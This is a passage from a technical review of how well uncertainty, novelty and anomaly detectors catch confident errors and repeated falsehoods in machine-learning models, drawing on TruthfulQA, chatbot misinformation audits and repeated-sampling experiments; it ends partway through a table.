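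| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar: everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Familiar: house numbers (SVHN) | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Familiar: wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | 86 | 188 |
| Everyday objects, with new classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers, with digits left out of training | 147 | 124 |
| Wildlife photographs, with classes left out of training | 267 | 360 |

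Distance performed worse than softmax confidence on all six familiar test sets in the study, but better on several tests with new classes. No method from the literature consistently outperformed softmax confidence across the full range of tests, which included blurred and otherwise corrupted images.

That result does not make softmax confidence a good detector of confident errors. On CIFAR-100 the transformer was right 91.6% of the time, and its confidence separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.903. This means that if you pair a random error with a random correct answer, the error ranks higher roughly one time in ten. The most confident errors account for many of those misranked pairs. Rounding can make the ranking worse. At the usual 32-bit precision, many of the highest probabilities round to exactly 1, so a monitor cannot rank those answers against each other. On CIFAR-10,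 a dataset with ten classes, this cut the transformer's AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit numbers to avoid the problem.

Improving novelty detection can make errors harder to find. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that many popular novelty-detection methods lower a classifier's confidence on familiar images that it labels correctly, which narrows the gap in confidence between those images and the ones it gets wrong. Many calibration methods had a similar effect, bringing average confidence into line with accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues got better results by training for flat minima, solutions where small changes to the model's parameters barely affect its performance. They argue that this lowers confidence on errors while preserving it on correct answers.

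Detecting novel inputs and detecting errors are overlapping tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) tested several novelty detectors on a CIFAR-10 classifier and reports that all of them separated new images much better from correctly classified familiar images than from misclassified ones. Many misclassified images must therefore have received scores like those of new images, so a novelty detector would catch some ordinary mistakes, but the confident errors are among those it would miss.

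One response is to score novelty and likely error separately and accept an answer only if it passes both checks. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give an example of why a single ranking can mislead. Training on images patched together from other images made a CIFAR-100 classifier better at recognizing handwritten digits as new, but worse at ranking its own errors on familiar images. In their tests, adding a novelty score to softmax confidence helped considerably when new inputs were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. Their main measure uses the best pair of thresholds for the test data, which an engineer would not know in advance, so the gains in practice could be smaller. An input that is both familiar and confidently misclassified still passes both checks.

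### Masking

Classical anomaly detection looks for unusual records in a dataset, often without a classifier or labels. It is relevant to false beliefs because many methods assume that bad records are rare or isolated, and this assumption fails when a falsehood is repeated.

Suppose a dataset contains ten valid measurements, the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and one faulty measurement, 20. A nearest-neighbour detector scores each value by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. With k = 2, the faulty value scores 11, because its second-nearest neighbour is 9. No valid value scores above 2, so the detector finds the fault easily. Suppose the dataset also contains two more faulty measurements, 20.1 and 20.2.

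| | Valid values, k = 2 | Faulty values, k = 2 | Valid values, k = 3 | Faulty values, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fault: 20 | 1 to 2 | 11 | 2 to 3 | 12 |
| Three faults: 20, 20.1, 20.2 | 1 to 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 2 to 3 | 10 to 10.2 |

With k = 2 and three faults, every faulty value looks more normal than every valid one, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0. Statisticians call this masking, because the anomalies hide one another. Setting k = 3 solves the problem here, since each faulty value's third-nearest neighbour is outside the group of faults, but this setting would also fail if there were ten more faults near 20. To choose k well, you need some idea of how large the group of anomalies is. Engineers who search for poisoned training examples as outliers face the same difficulty.

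*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) is the largest systematic test of such detectors, covering 30 algorithms and 57 datasets. Overall, no unsupervised detector (one that uses no labels) was statistically better than all the others. To see why, Han and colleagues generated four types of anomaly from models of real tabular data.

| Type | How the anomalies differ from normal records | Best unsupervised detector |
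|---|---|---|
| Local | Same centre, with five times the variance | Local outlier factor |
| Global | Spread evenly over a range slightly wider than the data's | k-nearest neighbours |
| Dependency | Plausible values, without the usual relations between them | k-nearest neighbours |
| Clustered | A group whose average is five times the normal average | One-class support vector machine |

The local outlier factor compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. It ranked first on local anomalies and second on dependency anomalies but did poorly on clustered ones, as expected from masking. The one-class support vector machine instead draws a boundary around most of the data.

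In another experiment, Han and colleagues copied each anomaly up to six times, in both the training and the test data. When each was copied six times, the median AUROC of the unsupervised detectors fell by 16.43%, while detectors that learned from labelled anomalies hardly changed. The area under the precision-recall curve went up, but it tends to be higher when the data contain more anomalies. Labels also helped with clustered anomalies, where a few examples were enough to represent the whole group. For the other three types, most detectors that used labels did worse than the best unsupervised one.

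One of the real datasets produced a result as extreme as the ten measurements above. That dataset contains 567,498 records of web connections, of which 2,211 are anomalies. The nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.034, so it nearly always rated an anomaly as more normal than a normal record. An isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a record from the rest, scored 0.9996 on the same data. Masking would explain the difference, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

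Density methods can detect some clustered anomalies. *Anomaly Detection with Variance Stabilized Density Estimation* (2023) reports that, over 16 of its datasets, one density-based detector had an average AUROC of about 0.99 for global anomalies and 0.86 for both clustered and local ones. The clustered scores ranged from 0.462 on a table of yeast proteins to 0.997 on a table of letter shapes. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) concludes that nearest-neighbour methods suit local anomalies, while methods based on projection or variance are more reliable for clustered ones. An engineer can use that advice only if they know the type of anomaly beforehand. Averages over mixed datasets hide the differences between anomaly types, and *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes newer benchmarks that separate results by medical task or type of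 cyberattack.

### Contaminated data and text

Learning from clean data gives a detector an advantage, but developers of language models lack clean data because their training sets already contain falsehoods. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection*, therefore fitted every detector to data that included the anomalies. In one test they mixed 25,000 normal ImageNet photographs from 25 categories with varying numbers of anomalies from 25 other categories. In another they kept anomalies at 20% and increased the normal images to 100,000. Photographs from the same category tend to look alike, so the anomalies could form groups. The researchers warn that local density methods may treat such anomalies as typical.

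Their own detector scores an item by how much removing it reduces the diversity of the whole dataset. It did best in both tests. In a simplified model where each group of data has its own separate set of features, a group's expected score depends on π/V, where π is the group's share of the data and V measures the variety within it. By this formula, small, varied groups get high scores and large groups of near-identical items get low ones. Thousands of pages repeating one false claim in similar words could therefore look less anomalous than a small, varied collection of accurate pages.

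The benchmark also included text, where the results were much weaker. Pasarkar and Dieng compared 12 detectors on text embeddings produced by two language models. In some review datasets, the anomalies were reviews with a different sentiment from the rest. On Amazon reviews, no detector had an AUROC above 0.61 with either model's embeddings. On IMDb film reviews, the scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. Two reviews of the same film can share most of their subject matter and vocabulary but reach opposite verdicts, and so can a page that repeats a medical myth and a page that corrects it. These datasets may therefore be a closer analogy to false beliefs than the images are.

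Even so, none of these anomaly tests uses claims labelled true or false. Most use images or tables, and their anomalies are records from another category or records that researchers altered. ADBench's artificial clusters of anomalies are also some distance from the normal data, whereas a false claim about knuckle-cracking can be very close to true ones. In all these benchmarks, anomalies are the minority. If nine in ten texts about knuckle-cracking repeat the myth that it causes arthritis, a detector that worked perfectly would flag the doctors' corrections.

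## Misinformation benchmarks and audits of public chatbots

To test a detector on false beliefs, researchers need claims labelled true or false. TruthfulQA, the source of the knuckle-cracking example, contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Lin and colleagues wrote each question to target a misconception that leads some people to answer falsely. Each question comes with a set of true answers, a set of false answers and a supporting source.

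TruthfulQA tested draft questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded those the model kept answering correctly when sampled repeatedly, which left 437. It then added 380 questions that drew on what had been learned from this testing but were not tried on the model first.

TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would get a perfect score. For this reason it also measures whether answers are informative. The best model in its 2021 tests, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access who answered 250 of the questions was truthful on 94% of them and both truthful and informative on 87%.

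Those scores are now history. The comparison between small and large models is still useful, because it bears on why models repeat myths.

### Why larger models did worse

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family, a pattern known as inverse scaling. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

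Imitative falsehoods would produce this pattern, because a larger model reproduces its training text more closely. But Lin and colleagues had selected many of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, and it might have failed for another reason, such as odd phrasing. They ran two experiments to check.

TruthfulQA reports two checks on whether the wording of its questions explains why larger models answered less truthfully. The first changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on these matched controls in every family, so the form of the questions probably didn't cause their errors on the originals. The second check paraphrased the original questions. Scores barely changed, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models still did worse than smaller ones. The paper also notes that GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend as GPT-3,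 although the questions had not been filtered against GPT-Neo/J.

Together these results are good evidence that phrasing was not the main cause. Lin and colleagues concede that weaknesses to do with the meaning of the questions are harder to rule out. None of the tests measured how often the training text asserts each myth, so the claim that the myths lie in well-covered regions remains a reasonable inference from the models' behaviour.

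Inverse scaling does not necessarily continue as models get larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and awarded prizes to 11 of 99 submissions. On several of the winning tasks, performance recovered in still larger models. They classified only one winner, a test of logical inference, as unwanted imitation of the training data. In four others, models favoured what they had memorized over what was in the prompt. For example, one task redefined π as 462 and required the model to use the new value. McKenzie and colleagues warn that such strong priors could be a problem when conventional wisdom is wrong, because a model might stick to it despite newer information in the prompt.

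Lin and colleagues also mention that a wrong answer key can easily produce inverse scaling by accident. If someone swapped the labels on simple true-or-false questions, better models would score worse. TruthfulQA's key is not perfect. An outside checker disagreed with it on 7 of 100 questions, and the researchers marked 6% of the human participant's answers false. They suspect that some of these were the outsiders' mistakes, and note that the differences between models were generally larger than these error rates.

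### Later versions and leaked answers

Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning to help more than increasing model size, and early results supported them. They report that models trained with new methods did better than the original models but still scored well below humans. These models included InstructGPT, which OpenAI tuned on people's ratings, and WebGPT, which could search the web.

The benchmark also has a multiple-choice form. The original version lists all the true and false reference answers to a question, and the number of each varies. The benchmark's makers have since published a version with one true and one false option per question, so random guessing is right 50% of the time and it is harder to guess the answer from the mix of options.

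Both versions are open to contamination, because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and later models may have trained on them. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by comparing 200 generated answers with the reference answers. None matched exactly, and 13 matched in part. The models checked are therefore unlikely to be reciting the reference answers wholesale, but a model could still learn from those answers and reword them.

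Contamination can distort tests of uncertainty as well as accuracy. A model that has learned a benchmark's answers will tend to be both right and confident on those questions, so its confidence may look more trustworthy than it would on a myth that no benchmark includes.

Accuracy does not measure confidence. A model that is truthful 58% of the time might have been uncertain about all of its errors or none of them. The original multiple-choice test comes closer to measuring confidence, because it compares how much probability the model gives to the true answers and to the false ones. In 2021 most models did worse than random guessing on this measure, and larger models did worse than smaller ones, so token probability was a poor guide to truth on these questions.

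### Myths compared with ordinary trivia

Recent studies mostly find that uncertainty scores separate right answers from wrong ones less well on TruthfulQA than on ordinary trivia, though the size of the gap varies between studies. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) offers the cleanest comparison because it applies the same methods to both kinds of question. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being true, had an average AUROC of 0.69 on TriviaQA and 0.55 on TruthfulQA.

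Semantic entropy has to be compared across studies. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA for one model, 0.72 on the NQ set of search questions and 0.84 on biomedical questions. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues report only 0.58. But *Uncertainty-Aware Fusion* (2025) reports 0.63 to 0.82 for six open models on TruthfulQA and concludes that uncertainty methods are effective there.

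| Signal | Source | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Grünefeld and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Output entropy | Grünefeld and colleagues | near 0.5 | near 0.5 |
| Gradient-based estimate | Grünefeld and colleagues | near 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | *Embedding Semantic Entropy* | 0.79 | – |
| Semantic entropy | Cho and colleagues | – | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | *Uncertainty-Aware Fusion* | – | 0.63 to 0.82 |

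In *Uncertainty-Aware Fusion*, semantic entropy has an average AUROC of 0.70 across the six models, which is lower than the TriviaQA figure but well above chance. Semantic entropy could reach this score while missing every myth that a model repeats consistently. Suppose that 70% of a model's errors are answers that vary from sample to sample, and that each has higher entropy than 90% of the correct answers. The other 30% are myths that the model repeats every time, so their entropy is zero. If half the correct answers also have zero entropy, each myth ties with those and ranks below the rest. Ties count as half, so the AUROC for the myths is 0.25. The overall AUROC is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.25, or about 0.70, but any threshold low enough to catch a repeated myth would also flag every correct answer.

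A low AUROC on TruthfulQA may exaggerate how badly an uncertainty signal would perform on a natural mix of questions about health or law. When Lin and colleagues built the benchmark, they discarded draft questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly but kept the ones it consistently got wrong. On the 437 filtered questions, GPT-3's most consistent answers should therefore nearly all be errors, and most of its correct answers should come from questions it answered inconsistently. A detector that treats consistency as a sign of correctness would do badly on these questions almost by construction. The effect is probably weaker for later models, which share only some of GPT-3's misconceptions.

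### A signal that did better on myths

The gradient-based estimate in the table has the opposite pattern to P(True). It starts from g, the gradient of an answer's probability with respect to the model's parameters, which measures how sharply that probability would change if the parameters shifted slightly. If Σ is the covariance of the parameters, meaning how uncertain each one is and how they vary together, then the variance of the answer's probability is roughly

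gᵀΣg.

Nobody can compute Σ for a large language model, so Grünefeld and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix. This treats all parameters as equally uncertain and makes the squared length of g the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They combine this with an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer. For text, they average the token probabilities first.

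They could instead have estimated Σ from a sample of text, but they show that this creates a bias towards whatever the sample covers. They trained a small language model to classify posts from 20 online newsgroups, then estimated Σ from posts on one subject at a time. When they used only computing posts, the uncertainty for other computing posts fell to 0.28 times its average level, relative to an estimate from all the data, while for the general discussion groups it rose to 1.88 times. For every subject they tried, uncertainty was lowest where the sample had the most data.

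The identity matrix contains no such information about coverage. This might help explain why the estimate is nearly useless on trivia, where errors often come from not knowing a fact, but does somewhat better on myths. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA questions involve a conflict between plausible answers, and that the parameters reflect this conflict. Even so, 0.63 is a weak result, because a randomly chosen error ranks below a randomly chosen correct answer more than a third of the time.

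### Probes and outside labels

Cho and colleagues got much better results on TruthfulQA with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. They gave each of 11 models, ranging from 124 million to 14 billion parameters, questions, each followed by a true or false answer, and trained the probe to tell the true answers from the false ones. On unseen questions, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. On standard question sets, the probes only matched output-based scores.

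This is consistent with the argument about two worlds with identical training data, because that argument applies to scores computed from the training data alone, and the probe also used TruthfulQA's answer key. Cho and colleagues also tested unsupervised baselines on the same activations, including the local outlier factor (the density comparison used in anomaly detection). Without labels, these baselines reached AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

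For the smallest model, a simple rule that compares an answer's activations with the averages for true and false answers needed only 25 labelled examples to get 90% of the way to its full performance. But probes trained on one question set transferred poorly, scoring between 0.39 and 0.66 on others. Only training on several sets together raised these scores, to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. The researchers also supplied the answers, so the test did not cover detecting a model's own mistakes as it writes.

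Probes may depend on familiar wording too. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes on four question sets, including TruthfulQA, and found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.98 on the original text. They then added typos, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translated the text into French and Spanish. Even when retrained on the altered text, the probes performed worse as the wording became less like the LLM training data.

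The amount of training data on a topic did not explain why the probes were more robust on some topics, such as marketing and sociology, than on others, such as history. Familiar wording helped the probes tell true statements from false ones, but there is no sign here that plentiful coverage of a topic also helped.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives a baseline for stated confidence in 11 commercial and open models on ordinary questions. Average confidence was 88%, against an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and underconfident on easy science trivia. None of the six question sets targets myths, and it's hard to guess how myths would fit the pattern. A question like "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" looks easy. If models are as confident on such questions as on easy trivia, they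 will be far more overconfident on them than the average gap suggests.

### NewsGuard's audits

Benchmarks such as TruthfulQA test models on old myths, usually without web access, while audits of public chatbots test the products people use on newer falsehoods. The best known audits come from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), NewsGuard put ten false claims to each chatbot in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

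NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten chatbots it tested repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames the change on web search, which made chatbots more willing to answer but exposed them to unreliable pages.

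The headline comparison is a little misleading because the chatbots answered only 69% of the prompts in 2024. About 26% of those answers repeated a false claim, so the rate among answers rose by about a third rather than doubling. The refusals are relevant because a monitor is supposed to make a system decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. If nothing else had changed between the two audits, the extra 17 points of false answers would all have come from the 31% of prompts that the chatbots used to decline, and they would have got about 55% of those wrong. The old refusals would then have fallen disproportionately on prompts that the chatbots were likely to get wrong. But other things did change, including the claims and the models, so this is only suggestive.

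The scores for individual chatbots are imprecise. Euronews (2025) lists failure rates ranging from 10% for Anthropic's Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, including 17% for Google's Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 47% for Perplexity. Each rate is based on only 30 answers, from three prompts about each of ten claims. The margin of error on ChatGPT's 40% is about 18 percentage points either way, and probably more, because the three prompts about one claim are not independent.

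NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for January 2026, when the company tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, on ten new claims. Rates also vary by language. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) audited chatbots in seven languages and counted false or missing answers in more than half of responses in Russian and Chinese.

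NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It says that AI companies use its data to fine-tune models and provide guardrails (NewsGuard, 2025), so a high failure rate helps advertise its products. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to look at how the company chooses its prompts. A third of them are attempts to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, which most users never make.

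Chatbots did better in an audit without such prompts. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard. They asked six chatbots with web access one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context.

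Some failed answers contained a warning. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A detector that looks for hedging words might have flagged this answer. NPR recorded what the chatbots said but not how confident they were, so its results can't show how often a detector would have worked.

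### Gaps in information or too much propaganda

The dispute over why chatbots repeat propaganda began with the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. It suggested that the network was flooding the web to get its claims into training data and search results, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

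In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues argue instead that chatbots cite such sites mainly when they run into a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little. They also criticize NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of prompts, using obscure questions, and counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

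For their own test they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim. The kind of question made a large difference:

- Three were about well-known claims, such as "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?" No answer to these cited a Pravda site.
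- Five came from NewsGuard's report and were highly specific. They produced 14 of the citations.
- Five closely matched obscure claims from Pravda sites, such as one about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia. They produced the other 20.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if flooding the web had worked, chatbots would have cited Pravda sites in answers to all kinds of questions. The study is good evidence that citations of these sites depend on a lack of better sources, but weaker evidence about training data, because a citation mostly reflects what a search returned. Reliable reports are also plentiful on well-known claims, so even a successful flood of propaganda might not show in the answers. The study covered one family of claims on a single day, and the researchers call it preliminary.

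The study repeated each question, so its data also give a rough idea of how consistent the errors were. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, and two runs of the same question disagreed 17% of the time on average. That rate would have been about 23% if the false answers had been scattered at random across questions, and zero if they had been perfectly repeatable. Many of Gemini's errors were therefore unstable enough for repeated sampling to detect. The other three chatbots had disagreement rates of only 3–4%, but they made too few errors to support much of a conclusion.

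### What each account predicts for a coverage signal

Chatbots may fail because there is little information on a topic or because propaganda has saturated it. These two accounts are compatible, since a data void is a shortage of *reliable* text and can exist alongside any amount of false text. A coverage signal should flag the question when there is little text of any kind, but it will miss the error when propaganda has made coverage high.

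| Reliable text | False text | Expected answer | Coverage signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Scarce | A guess, or whatever little exists | Flags it |
| Scarce | Plentiful | False | Misses the error |
| Plentiful | Scarce | True | Accepts it, correctly |
| Plentiful | Plentiful | Depends on how the system weighs its sources | Accepts it, right or wrong |

The first two rows are both data voids in Alyukov and colleagues' sense, but a coverage signal would work only in the first. Lawfare similarly argues that a story can saturate fringe websites and so fill a void left by mainstream outlets. In *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard analysts Talbot and Olson (2025) cite both repetition and scarce or delayed reliable information as causes.

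Even in the first row, the result depends on what the signal counts. The full claim about 13 laboratories in Armenia may be very rare in training text, but "biological laboratories", "Pentagon" and "Armenia" are not. An average over short phrases, like the one Zhang and colleagues used for trivia, could easily make the question look well covered.

Some evidence suggests that propaganda reaches training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for it in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train models on. The archive held only 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024, but about 40,000 a year later. That is still tiny compared with the roughly two billion pages in a single monthly release. But for a narrow topic that almost nobody else writes about, even a small number of pages could be most of what exists.

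DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, also tested whether a model had absorbed such material. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the first sentence of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023, and DFRLab notes that there was little non-Russian reporting on the subject, which would put the subject in the second row of the table. The test does not show that the model would present the article's claims as true, or how a chatbot built on it would answer a question about the laboratories.

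The number of archived pages was an unreliable guide to what the model had learned. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. It also held many sites run by Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, but the pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text because the archive's crawler does not run the scripts that load it. The model's training data end in December 2023, before Pravda produced most of its content, so the test provides almost no evidence about Pravda itself.

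In some languages the imbalance has a legal cause. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filtered Russian-language training data by topic. They explain that most Russian text on the web comes from Russia, where the law suppresses views that differ from the state's. On some subjects, unfiltered training data would contain many documents that agree with each other and few that dissent, so uncertainty signals based on coverage or disagreement would give little warning. A similar imbalance could contribute to the high failure rates NewsGuard found in Russian, but a shortage of reliable text could also explain them.

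Publishing corrections to fill gaps in coverage may reduce chatbots' errors, but it does not always prevent them. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher quoted by NPR, found that AI tools are inaccurate more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and others also found that fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, received misinformation from several models both before and after it had published articles about the claims.

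One reason may be that a chatbot cannot always reach the better source. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) points out that AI companies that respect the BBC's restrictions may find its journalism harder to retrieve than pages with less legal protection. Reliable text can therefore be plentiful on the web but scarce among the pages a chatbot retrieves. Chatbots can also find reliable text that is rare on the web. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR about false stories for which the only correction was in Turkish, and the chatbot found and used it.

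For chatbots that search the web, a coverage signal based on training data may measure the wrong thing. The stories in NPR's test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so many were probably too recent to be in the chatbots' training data. Such a signal could have flagged most of the questions, including the three-quarters that the chatbots handled correctly. The pages the chatbots retrieved probably had more effect on whether they answered correctly. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. An engineer could build a warning signal from the publishers of the retrieved pages without access to the training data, but someone would first have to decide which publishers to trust.

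## Experiments that ask a model the same question many times

NewsGuard and NPR recorded chatbots' answers, but not whether the same chatbot would have answered differently on another try. To find out, researchers sample many answers to one question and check whether the wrong ones repeat. Semantic entropy uses the same kind of sampling, but in these experiments the researchers already have the correct answers, so they can separate errors that repeat from errors that vary and test a detector on each group.

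In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues compare a model's greedy answer, produced by choosing the most probable token at every step, with 15 more answers sampled at random. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and all 15 samples mean the same thing as it. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many self-consistent errors, or more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

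### How temperature hides dissent

Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 squares them before rescaling, which favours the most probable token.

Suppose a single token decides the answer, and at temperature 1 the model gives the false answer a probability of 0.9 and the true one 0.1. At temperature 0.5, the false answer's probability rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988.

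| Temperature | Chance that one sample is false | Chance that all 15 are false | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 21% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 83% | 245 |

In both rows, the same model gives the true answer a probability of 10%. With only two possible answers, a false one needs a probability of only 0.82 to have an even chance of appearing in all 15 samples at temperature 0.5. Some self-consistent errors may therefore come from models that gave the false answer a probability well below 1.

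Nucleus sampling, another common setting, can completely hide disagreement among the samples. It keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their combined probability reaches a limit such as 0.95, and discards the rest. In this example, the temperature setting raises the false token's probability to 0.988, which passes the limit by itself, so the true answer would never appear, however many samples an engineer drew. Sampling at temperature 1 without this cut-off would preserve the disagreement, but it would also make some correct answers vary more.

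### Detectors tested on repeated errors

On SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy detected Llama 3.1 8B's inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC on the model's self-consistent errors was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

That result follows partly from how Tan and colleagues selected these errors: they chose errors that showed no spread, and semantic entropy measures spread. If the score uses the same 15 samples and the same judgement of meaning, every self-consistent error has zero entropy. Like the repeated myths in the TruthfulQA example, such an error can at best tie with a correct answer, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. On that assumption, an AUROC of 0.46 mainly shows that about 92% of the correct answers also had zero entropy.

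The results for other detectors are more informative. Tan and colleagues tried four kinds, including token probability, and all of them did worse on self-consistent errors. Token probability partly depends on the selection, since an answer usually needs a high probability to appear in all 15 samples. But it could still have separated an answer at 0.82 from one at 0.999.

Probes provide the cleanest comparison. A probe trained on another dataset scored 0.91 on inconsistent errors and 0.73 on self-consistent ones. It used the model's activations for a single answer, so the definition of a self-consistent error did not guarantee that it would fail. The drop suggests that the probe was partly detecting the model's own uncertainty. But 0.73 is still well above chance, so the activations also contained some sign of error that repeated sampling misses.

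Pranav Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues (2026) examine the circularity in *The Detectability Gap*. They drew three answers per question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and counted an error as repeated if at least two of the three answers matched. Disagreement between answers detected scattered errors with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but repeated errors with an AUROC of only 0.34 to 0.55. They treat this gap as a description, not independent evidence, because the disagreement score and the grouping of errors measure almost the same thing.

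They then kept the same groups but scored each question by how much the wording of the whole response varied. Repeated errors were still harder to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.13 to 0.29. For one model, they also drew 18 responses per question, using nine to sort the errors and the other nine to score them. The gap remained on two datasets but was small on the third. Even this does not fully separate sorting from scoring, because a model that repeats itself in nine samples will usually do so in the next nine.

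Their strictest test used only one response at a time. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps. Detectors trained on when each word of the answer became fixed, and on how confident the model was beforehand, scored 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors and 0.64 to 0.89 on scattered ones. The gap was statistically significant on all three datasets for LLaDA but on only one for Dream. Like Tan and colleagues' probe, this test suggests that repeated errors are detectable, but harder to detect than scattered ones. LLaDA's average confidence, by contrast, was about 0.95 to 0.97 whether it was right or wrong.

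Tan and colleagues also noticed that different models often make different self-consistent errors. Their cross-model probe therefore uses a second model as a verifier and combines evidence from both models' internal activations. The probe substantially improved detection of self-consistent errors in three model families. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* relies on a similar pattern: when the first model's samples all agree on an answer, other models disagree with it more if it is wrong. Such methods help less the more often models share the same errors.

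### How often models repeat an error

Estimates of how common confident errors are vary widely because researchers use different criteria. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave identical text in all ten samples for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) call an error a delusion if the model is more confident in it than it is, on average, in its correct answers. One of their measures of confidence is agreement across samples.

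| Source | What counts as a repeated error | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
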